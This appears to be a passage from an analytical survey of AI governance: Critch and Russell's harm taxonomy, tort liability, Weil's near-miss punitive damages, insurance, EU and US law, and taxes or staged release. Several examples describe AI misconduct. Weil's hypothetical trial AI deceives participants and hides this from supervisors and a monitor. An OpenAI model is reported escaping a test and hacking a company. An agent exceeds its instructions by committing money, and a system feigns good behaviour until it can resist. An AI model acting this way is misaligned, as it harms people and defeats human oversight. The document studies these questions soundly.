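*TASRA* (2023), by Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, reworks the scheme around accountability and widens it from extinction to any harm on the scale of a whole society. It classifies harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. If no unified group created the technology, responsibility is diffuse. If one did, the harm may be bigger than the group expected, worse than it expected, a side effect it was willing to accept, or the deliberate work of criminals or a state.

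A group is wilfully indifferent when it foresees widespread harm and allows it for the sake of profit or influence. In ARCHES, indifference is one motive for deploying an MPAI. In Critch and Russell's scheme, it covers ordinary businesses, including those that pollute or spread misinformation. In one of their stories, a company's software automatically tries different settings on its users and learns to make them cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Some employees object, but outside auditors cannot understand the software and find no proof of wrongdoing, so the company carries on. A lawsuit would have an obvious defendant but not enough evidence. Critch and Russell therefore want companies to keep their systems understandable to auditors, and suggest that companies with many users keep accounts of how they affect people's well-being.

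Critch and Russell give the 2010 "flash crash" as a real example of diffuse responsibility. Stock-trading algorithms from various companies interacted and wiped more than $1tn off the US stock market within minutes, though people later reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also describe a fictional case in which people cannot reverse the damage. A "production web" of automated companies supply one another with materials, buildings and machines. They make cheap goods and at first improve most people's lives. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out.

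Critch told an earlier version of the story in a blog post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In that version, the cheap goods make it difficult or impossible to bring a case against the companies, because US antitrust policy focuses mainly on harm to consumers. Critch also argues that shutting down one company may achieve little, since competition would push another to take its place.

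The story does not explain why each company's software, if it did what its owners wanted, would fail to warn them that the oxygen was running out. That failure would seem to lie in individual systems, and a regulator could act against each company separately. A possible reply is that competition leads owners to supervise their software less and less, because a company that stops to check loses business to one that does not. Every owner might want all the companies to slow down but be unable to do so alone. The story is fiction and does not show how likely such an outcome is. But if this reply is right, the law would have to restrain all the competitors together.

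Critch and Russell recommend regulating algorithms much like food and drugs. They also suggest that companies report very large uses of computing power. They think inspecting companies one at a time would not be enough, because every company involved might miss a harmful interaction. They want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and assess whether people could still shut them down. Like ARCHES, the paper does not define the legal powers of such institutions.

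### Four objectives for governance

ARCHES proposes four objectives for those who build and govern powerful AI. One is to make it easier for governments, companies and others to govern the technology together, by exchanging reliable information and commitments. A group with varied members is less likely to overlook a danger, or to accept it for one member's benefit. Critch and Krueger also warn that institutions that depend on one another can fail together, interfere with each other's operations in unexpected ways, fall into groupthink, or collude to gain power over rivals or the public.

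If several companies or states shared control of the same AI system, for example by each feeding in its own beliefs and values, they would have less reason to race to be first. Critch and Krueger warn that this may be hard to do while respecting antitrust law, which exists to prevent companies from gaining too much power by working together. The 100 firms in the example above could face the same difficulty if they agreed to split the cost of a test. The conflict between cooperation and antitrust law became more important in practice in 2026, when leading developers began to discuss slowing down together.

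Another objective is to reduce idiosyncratic risk-taking. One group might accept some risk of extinction to advance a political cause, but a group that doesn't share the cause would face the same danger and have reason to object. Critch and Krueger suggest letting any member of a varied oversight committee start a shutdown. This works only if the members want different things. Two companies that both expect to profit from a release might still agree to impose the risk on everyone else. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that adding members can also diffuse responsibility.

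Finally, they propose existential safety systems, which are organisations or automated tools whose main purpose is to protect the global public. Such a system might monitor the spread of the ability to build destructive technology, forecast dangerous inventions, warn of conflicts between powerful states or companies, or order AI systems to shut down. Critch and Krueger think some government agencies may already qualify. An organisation with these powers could do great harm if misused, so many countries would demand a share in running it, and they might never agree on the terms. It would also need the legal right to inspect private systems and enforce shutdown orders on companies that refuse, which only legislation or a treaty could provide.

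## Making developers pay after harm occurs

Courts that award damages already exist and are open to anyone with an injury, whereas an organisation with the power to shut down AI systems would have to be created. Some lawyers therefore want liability to be the main way to control AI risk. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes the fullest case for this in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil argues that the central problem with frontier AI is an externality and that damages address it directly. A tax suits carbon emissions because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. Weil expects victims to be able to trace most AI harms to a particular system and its developer, while the risk that any one development decision adds is hard to measure in advance. That favours charging developers for harm after it occurs.

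### What developers already owe

Tort law, which requires people who wrongfully harm others to compensate them, already covers AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that everyone in the United States owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. They give three examples of how a developer might breach it. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. A company releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a worm.

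In each case a court would ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring precautions that are standard in the industry counts heavily against a defendant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards therefore already have legal force. In US courts, a developer can't always defend itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless.

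Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes that courts instead treat advanced AI like explosives, as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability. Courts may not agree, since Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges rarely add to the list of such activities and usually don't apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. Even if advanced AI were added, it could lose that status as more companies build powerful models, because an activity may drop off the list once it becomes common.

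Product liability combines strict rules with rules that resemble negligence, and the mix varies by state. Whether an AI model is a product is unsettled, since courts have more often said that software is not one unless it is part of a physical object. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even if models are products, these rules may not cover harm from a model that nobody sold. That includes stolen models, many that developers give away, and those that do damage during internal testing, as when an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked another company.

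Negligence covers all of those routes, but it protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, because the agent is not a legal person and the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty of care against releasing AI agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

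### Causation, foreseeability and misuse

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to show that both the model and the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Suppose a model gives a patient dangerous medical advice after its developer skipped a safety test. The patient must show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Weil thinks this will often be impossible because nobody can trace the reasons for a model's behaviour, and he sees this difficulty as a reason to adopt strict liability.

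Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed such requirements when they would otherwise defeat a class of deserving claims, as they did for workers with cancers caused by asbestos. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation because the defendant's act was negligent for raising the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. If a model steals money without being instructed to, the jury could infer from the theft itself that the developer had been careless.

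Victims cannot make a developer pay if they cannot prove which model caused the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download usually cannot. If an attacker uses a downloadable model in a cyberattack, the victims will therefore find it harder to prove which model it was. The need to prove causation thus gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may decide that publishing the model was itself careless, but that strict liability does not offset it at all.

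Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to decide when an AI agent chooses its own steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Neither he nor the developer could have predicted those particular steps. A court could say that agents exceeding their instructions is foreseeable in general. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but it doesn't settle how much of the blame belongs to the user. Yao proposes using the interaction log to find where the agent went beyond the task the user had authorised.

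When a criminal misuses a model, the developer may argue that the criminal alone is responsible. Modern courts tend to accept this only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies will struggle to argue that cyberattacks or biological weapons were unforeseeable, since many have publicly warned of both. But judges have sometimes shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings for policy reasons, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about AI in the same way.

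These obstacles would make many lawsuits slow and uncertain, but courts and legislatures know how to reduce them. They can't, however, make a developer pay more in damages than it can afford. Weil's main proposal addresses this problem.

### Weil's near-miss damages

Compensatory damages cover the harm a plaintiff has suffered. Punitive damages are an extra sum, usually awarded for malicious or reckless conduct. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened but did not. Nobody can collect damages after a true catastrophe, but sometimes a system will do a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done a far greater one. The developer can pay in that case, so Weil would have the court charge it for the catastrophic risk as well.

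His example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug badly injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2bn. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20m in punitive damages, so the developer and the company that deployed the system would together pay the full $2bn.

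The example leaves out the probability of the accident. A $2bn award makes the developer take full account of a $2bn expected harm only if the clinical trial was certain to go wrong. If there was a 10% chance of the accident, the developer would have expected to pay only $200m when it decided to deploy the system. To give the right incentive, the court has to divide the expected harm from the catastrophe by the probability of the accident.

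### An illustration: charging for the near miss

Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that the developer can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm, for which no court could collect damages. The disaster's expected cost is $10 trillion divided by 100,000, or $100m. Because the accident will occur only once in every 1,000 releases, the punitive award for it must be 1,000 times $100m, or $100bn.

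In general, if *p* is the probability of the accident, *q* the probability of the disaster and *H* the harm the disaster would do, the punitive damages must equal *qH/p*, so they are larger when the accident is less likely.

| Chance of the accident | Punitive damages required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion |

In the last row, the accident is as rare as the disaster, so the award is as large as the disaster's harm, which nobody could pay. Weil's method works only when near misses are much more common than disasters.

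Many companies could not pay even the $100bn award. A developer with $20bn could pay no more than that, so its expected payment would be $20m, a fifth of the $100m it should be. The method therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not eliminate it.

This is one reason the proposal includes compulsory insurance. If the law required the developer to carry $100bn of cover before release, a fair premium would be $100m, the expected cost of the disaster. The developer would pay it upfront, whether or not an accident ever happened. Weil suggests that the required cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor persuade investors to put up the money instead couldn't deploy the model. The law would also have to allow insurers to cover punitive damages, because some states, including California and New York, prohibit it.

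### Where near-miss damages could fail

Weil acknowledges that his method works badly if developers don't expect near misses. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist people would cause no earlier accident for which a court could punish its developer. A company that considered this the most likely route to disaster would expect to pay almost nothing. Compulsory insurance would not help much, because insurers would cover the same awards and expect them to be just as rare. To make insurance more effective, the law would have to require cover for the disaster itself, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion.

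Developers might also prevent the accidents without preventing the disasters. Suppose a filter halves the chance of the accident in the illustration but does nothing about the disaster. If courts kept the award at $100bn, the filter would halve the developer's expected bill even though the risk of disaster was unchanged. A court that understood this would double the award to $200bn, but then even fewer developers could pay it. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either this problem or a lack of near misses, although he gives no evidence that they are unlikely.

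The chance of disaster is also hard to estimate. In the illustration, a jury that put it at 1 in 10,000 would award $1 trillion, and one that put it at 1 in a million would award $10bn. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to help a jury choose between them. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. This is a good reply, but a jury needs a more precise estimate than a regulator does. In the early release described at the start, an authority would refuse permission whether the chance of the accident was 0.5% or 5%. A jury awarding near-miss damages would have to know which it was, because the award would be ten times larger at 5%.

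US law would have to change as well. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could rarely prove against an AI developer. Weil says state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The constitutional limit on the size of punitive awards is a harder constraint. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and it rejected one of 145 times the compensation. The awards in the clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation. Weil's best precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. However, TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants courts to allow such awards against developers who may only have misjudged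 a risk.

### Should liability come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill the gap until legislators pass proper safety rules, and keep it afterwards as a supplement. Its advantages, in their view, are that courts can judge each case on its facts without updating a rulebook, and that companies would find it harder to capture the courts of fifty states than a single agency. But they also think that damages can't deter harms larger than a company's assets, and that tort law does little about election interference and other harms that involve no injury or property damage. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent.

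Another concern about liability is what economists call the winner's curse. If ten companies estimate the risk of the same kind of model, the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to release its model. The threat of damages won't stop a company that sincerely believes it will never have to pay them, but a safety rule binds the company whatever it believes.

In his reply, Weil concedes that judges would move too slowly. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, because companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay. His answer to the winner's curse is compulsory insurance, which brings in a more cautious decision-maker. But if an insurer can stop a release by refusing cover, it is in effect granting licences, and Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether a regulator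 or an insurer should decide what level of safety is enough.

Weil makes two arguments for liability over agency regulation. The first, which comes from Shavell, is that companies know more about the risk than agencies do, so Weil expects some rules to be too strict and others too lax. The second is that an agency can order companies to adopt known precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new precautions. This second argument is strong, but it applies only to strict liability, because a company facing a negligence claim usually needs to show only that it took established precautions.

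Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about strict liability, citing Shavell's finding that judgment-proof injurers, who can't pay for all the harm they cause, take more care under negligence. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can choose between a release with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the damage would bankrupt the developer in either case, so only negligence gives it a reason to choose the safer release. Near-miss damages would weaken this objection because a court would charge five times as much for the more dangerous release, but only if the developer or its insurer could pay the difference.

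His other objection is that strict liability can discourage uses of AI that benefit outsiders. Suppose a user asks a model for code that could help an attacker but would more often help people defend their systems. A developer that is strictly liable for every attack, and earns nothing from the defence, will tend to have the model refuse. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse, and that no government is likely to run a scheme detailed enough to reward each useful answer. He seems right about ordinary uses of AI, but the objection is much weaker for a model that could help cause a pandemic, because few benefits would be worth that risk.

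Ramakrishnan also argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating the dangers of its model, because the investigation creates evidence for future plaintiffs. This matters a great deal for AI because the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He suggests extra damages for companies that fail to hire independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe, but he doubts that this would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article he had suggested that detailed safety rules might be premature, but by 2026 he considered regulation before harm occurs urgently necessary.

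Weil lists further gaps. Developers could move to countries with weaker liability, and they may be unable to protect their models from a hostile state's hackers. Liability also can't cover some effects of competition. No court would hold a company responsible if it published a model, foreign rivals learned from it, and a third company then rushed out an unsafe system to stay ahead. This resembles Critch and Krueger's uncoordinated development. Weil accepts that some direct regulation of open releases may be necessary.

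### When insurers make an industry safer

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this effect. Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but he states that it did not fund the research.

An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it may fund safety research, inspect customers, and charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. In Trout's model, insurance makes an industry safer when these efforts outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care. The possible gain is largest when companies were already too careless before they bought insurance, whether because they were judgment-proof (unable to pay for all the harm they might cause), were racing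 one another, or had overconfident founders. Trout finds all three in frontier AI. He expects insurance to help more with catastrophes that harm outsiders than with products that injure their buyers, who can take their business elsewhere.

Insurers don't always do this work. Trout reports cases in which they underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Competition among insurers could also bring back the winner's curse, because each developer would tend to buy from whichever insurer thought its model safest. Trout therefore recommends requiring only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The requirement would encourage them to use a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement with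 a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only the developer, because the developer would still bear the risk.

A mutual gives each member a reason to watch the others, but its members might also agree to go easy on one another. No insurer has past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so it would have to work out how a disaster might happen and estimate the probability of each step, much as juries would under Weil's proposal. Unlike a jury, the insurer would risk its own money on the estimate.

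### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the owners of American nuclear plants would have to pay after an accident and required them to insure themselves up to that limit. Under a 1975 amendment, if damages exceed one plant's insurance, the owners of all other reactors must each contribute up to a fixed amount. Victims bear any losses beyond the combined total unless Congress decides to help.

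In a 2024 workshop paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout drew on this precedent to propose strict, limited and exclusive liability for frontier developers. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, since insurers rarely accept unlimited risk. Under exclusive liability, victims would claim only from the developer, even if another company had adapted or operated the model. Victims would know whom to sue, and a single insurer would have reason to study the whole risk. But a careless operator would escape payment unless the developer could control its conduct by contract.

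Weil objects mainly to the cap on liability. In the early-release example, if the law capped the developer's liability at $50bn and required it to insure up to the cap, a fair premium would be $500m. The developer would still release, because it stands to gain $2bn. Weil also argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can reasonably carry the remaining risk, whereas nobody knows how to make AI safe at any level of capability. He is right that a low cap defeats the purpose of a law meant to prevent catastrophes. But a law with no cap may only appear stricter, because a bankrupt developer pays no more than it has. The choice between a high cap and no cap depends on whether insurers would cover more under a high cap than developers could pay on their own.

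### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. Friedman models this on the guaranty funds through which American insurance companies cover a failed insurer's debts. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

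In the early release, the developer would leave $480bn of the harm unpaid. A rival with a quarter of the industry's remaining risk would owe $120bn. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the release costs that rival an expected $1.2bn and earns it nothing. The rival would therefore have good reason to share its safety techniques with the developer or press the developer to delay. Friedman expects companies to sign safety agreements and form mutual insurers like those of large American law firms. He also suggests an exemption from antitrust law, which would remove one of the obstacles to cooperation that Critch and Krueger identified.

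Each company might take less care if it expected its rivals to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals contribute. That company would then have the same incentive to be careful as it has today, and its rivals would have a new incentive to watch it. He also considers asking rivals to pay earlier in exceptional cases, such as to save a company that is close to a breakthrough in safety. That seems unwise, because every failing developer would claim to be close to such a breakthrough.

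The formula is the weak part of the scheme because it measures a company's size better than its carelessness. A large developer with excellent safety practices could owe more than a reckless small one. Rivals would also need to inspect each other's systems, and they might use that access to obstruct or copy competitors. Even the entire industry could not pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. After an AI catastrophe of that size, the value of AI companies would probably collapse just when they had to pay.

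The scheme also would not help when no court can find anyone liable, as in the production web that Critch and Russell describe. Friedman says the scheme depends on good underlying liability law.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has abandoned its plan for a liability law specific to AI. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did.

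A new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026, although products already on the market by then will stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but must still show that the product was defective. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The new directive also removes the option countries had under the 1985 rules to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products.

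The directive does more to help people injured by a faulty AI product than to address catastrophic risk. It does not cover businesses' losses or purely financial harm, so much of the damage from an attack on a country's banks would fall outside it. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that the developer of a poorly understood model might well use. The directive only provides compensation for harm, so nobody is liable under it for a near miss.

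According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is still the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. California's AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Yao notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability.

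Other proposals would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors their systems make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because he feared it would remove emerging forms of accountability without replacing them. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary even of conditional protection, because a company that can avoid liability by obeying a fixed set of rules has little reason to take further precautions.

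*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute justifies the bill by arguing that a single failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. The risk of such damage is a good reason to prevent these failures, but it also means that strict liability alone would leave most of the damage uncompensated.

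## Taxes, licences and bans before harm occurs

A government can tax, license or ban the release of an AI system before it causes harm. After an extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive damages, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than anyone could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay on AI liability, points out that the damages from a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Even at $1m for each death, they would come to $1 trillion.

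Taxing the developer before harm occurs also reduces the sum it must pay. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, repeats Shavell's example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1m of pollution damage. The firm could pay only a tenth of the damages, but it could easily pay the expected harm of $10,000. Likewise, the developer in the early-release example could not pay for the accident, but a $5bn tax beforehand would exceed its $2bn gain and stop the release.

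### What a tax on AI could measure

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an activity imposes on others. Its main advantage is that the state doesn't have to tell developers how to be safe. A developer that finds a cheap way to halve its risk pays half the tax, provided the tax office can tell that the risk has halved.

That is difficult for AI, so the state might tax something easier to count, such as computing power. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on data about pathogens could be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate novels. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing power, so a tax rate that was right one year would be too low for the same danger a few years later.

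The state could instead tax deployment, for example by charging for each user. This would suit harms that grow with use, such as fraud and political polarisation, but not a pandemic, which a single user might cause, or damage that a system does while its developer is still testing it.

The most direct tax would be on measured risk. Each model would undergo a set of safety tests, and its developer would pay more for a worse score. But developers would have a reason to train models to do well on those tests, whether or not the models became safer.

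Even with good tests, the state would struggle to set the tax, just as a jury would struggle to set near-miss damages, because the right amount depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the law valued each of eight billion lives at $1m, the tax on a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $8bn. At one in a billion it would be $8m, which a large developer could easily pay, and at one in 10,000 it would be $800bn, which would amount to a ban.

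### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, preprint, May 2026) examines how a tax works when the developer and the regulator estimate the risk differently. The model has one developer, many identical households and two periods. Each additional user harms everyone else by an unknown amount. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and neither revises its estimate just because the other disagrees.

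In the first period, the developer can sell to everyone or run a beta test with a limited group. A test on *m* people produces useful information with probability (*m*/*k*)^*a*, where *k* is the number of testers that guarantees it. Because *a* is less than 1, each additional tester raises this probability by less than the one before. Everyone sees the result, and the developer can withdraw the product in the second period. Without regulation, the developer releases too widely because it counts only its own share of the harm.

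If the regulator and the developer agreed about the risk and the developer could always pay, a tax equal to the actual damage would lead the developer to make the choice that society would make, because the developer would bear the whole cost. When they disagree, an optimistic developer expects to owe little tax and releases too much. The regulator can avoid this by charging in advance, based on its own estimate of the expected harm, but the developer may still run too large a test.

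In a simplified example, a model would earn $2bn a year and bring no other benefit. A year of full release would do $10bn of damage to outsiders if the model is harmful and none if it is safe. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it is harmful, and the developer thinks the chance is 10%. The table gives expected totals over two years.

| First-year choice | Chance of learning the truth | Gain to society, as the regulator sees it | Developer's expected profit if it pays for actual harm | Developer's expected profit if it pays a tax in advance |
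|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 10% of people | 50% | +$200m | +$1.5bn | +$600m |
| Test on 30% of people | 90% | $0 | +$2.02bn | +$720m |
| Release to everyone | 100% | −$2bn | +$2.8bn | −$1.2bn |

For the smaller test, the regulator counts $200m in revenue and $500m in expected harm in the first year. There is a 25% chance that the test shows the model to be safe, which would allow the developer to earn $2bn in the second year, so expected second-year revenue is $500m. The expected net gain is $200m.

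A developer that pays only for actual harm releases its model to everyone at once. Taxing the developer in advance prevents this, but the developer still chooses the larger test. It is 90% sure the model is safe, so it expects the test to lead to a profitable release and values the test's information more than the regulator does.

The regulator could correct this with a surcharge of $400m on the smaller test and $720m on the larger one. But to calculate those sums, it would have to know that the developer's own estimate was 10%. A developer that shared the regulator's view would owe no surcharge, so every developer has a reason to claim to be as worried as the regulator.

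Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. In the first stage, the regulator allows immediate release if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm, and otherwise limits the size of the test. In the second, it uses what people have learned to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the product. In the example, the regulator would limit the test to 10% of people, and the limit would bind every developer regardless of its private beliefs. In their model, the rule also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they do. A tax that took all the revenue of anyone who exceeded the limit could achieve the same result, but it would effectively be a ban.

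The result depends heavily on whose estimate is used, and Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's. If the developer's estimate of 10% were correct, immediate release would be worth $2.8bn to society and the small test only $1bn, so the limit would cost society $1.8bn. The model shows how to impose a regulator's judgement on a developer that disagrees, but not that this judgement is better. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that a tax on actual harm performs well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts or tax offices can enforce payment.

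The two-stage rule is also less convincing for extinction than for fraud and polarisation. A small test does little damage in the model because harm is proportional to the number of users. In reality, one tester might use an AI system to start an epidemic, or the system might behave well throughout the test and become dangerous later.

Financial regulators already have some experience with staged release. Since Britain introduced a sandbox in 2015, more than 50 have adopted sandboxes, which let firms try a product on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 so that the company could learn about the risks. This suggests that companies will sometimes test without a government order. Companies also test voluntarily in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, but they choose larger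 tests than society would want.

### Waiting when the damage may be permanent

The two-stage rule assumes that a regulator can withdraw a harmful product. Guerreiro and colleagues treat a permanent release as a special case in which the regulator decides once, allowing the release if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm and forbidding it otherwise.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason to be more cautious. In their model, people learn more about the risk of disaster over time whether or not they adopt the technology, so adopting it later can be better.

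Suppose the regulator thinks there is only a 15% chance that the model in the example is harmful. Releasing it irreversibly would bring an expected gain of $500m a year, or $1bn over two years, so a regulator that could decide only once would approve it. But if researchers will learn within a year whether the model is harmful, even if it isn't released, waiting is better. There is an 85% chance that the model will prove safe and earn $2bn in the second year, an expected gain of $1.7bn. If the regulator could withdraw a harmful model after the first year, immediate release would be best, with an expected gain of $2.2bn.

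Guerreiro and colleagues report that in a model by Gans (2024), faster adoption can instead be justified if it is reversible, because people learn about the harm by using the technology.

These are all theoretical results about what would be best under certain assumptions, and they disagree mainly because the assumptions differ. For AI, the best policy depends largely on whether anyone can withdraw a system and whether people learn anything by waiting. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If researchers can learn about the dangers of powerful systems only by building them, they would learn less during a pause than Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model.

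### Avi-Yonah's tax on the AI system itself

In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes a tax that officials could adjust as the technology changed. He describes the European Union's approach as sorting AI systems into risk levels once, and he doubts that a legislature's list would stay accurate. He also thinks taxes often work better than bans. The United States banned alcohol, had to amend its constitution again to lift the ban, and now discourages drinking with a fairly heavy tax.

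Avi-Yonah proposes that governments create an index for each kind of harm. One might measure how much of a language model's training data is under copyright, and another how often the model invents facts. The income tax on a system would depend on its scores. He draws on the ratings that investors use to compare companies' environmental, social and governance records.

The tax would fall on the AI program rather than the company that owns it, because a company like Google does many other things. To allow this, the law would treat the program as a legal person, as it treats a corporation. Each country would tax the program based on where its users live, since a developer can easily move its servers.

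Avi-Yonah would encourage developers to put each AI program in a separate company by making those that refused fully liable for whatever the program did. He expects every developer to accept, because owners of a separate company have limited liability. The serious drawback is that a company owning a single AI program may have few other assets, so the scheme would worsen the judgment-proof problem in order to collect a tax. Kovac, who is more concerned with that problem, opposes a new legal personality for AI.

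An income tax also has the wrong base for catastrophic risk, because developers would owe nothing on a dangerous system that earns no income. That would include many models that developers give away and all those still in testing. The proposal is better suited to harms that are frequent and easy to count. Officials could build an index of invented facts because models produce so many of them, but they could not build one for human extinction because there are no past cases to count.

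### Licences on the model of medicines or nuclear plants

Kovac expects the judgment-proof problem to undermine liability when an AI system develops in ways its designers did not intend. One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude a small firm whose product does more good than harm. Kovac concludes that the law should rely on safety rules that apply before harm occurs, and suggests a specialised regulator, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, for superhuman AI. Scherer had earlier proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act with its own agency.

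Arbel and colleagues would have regulators intervene earlier in a system's life. Under the licensing scheme they describe, a developer would need approval before building a new AI system or using one in a new setting. Officials would review the system's design, goals, training, tests and deployment.

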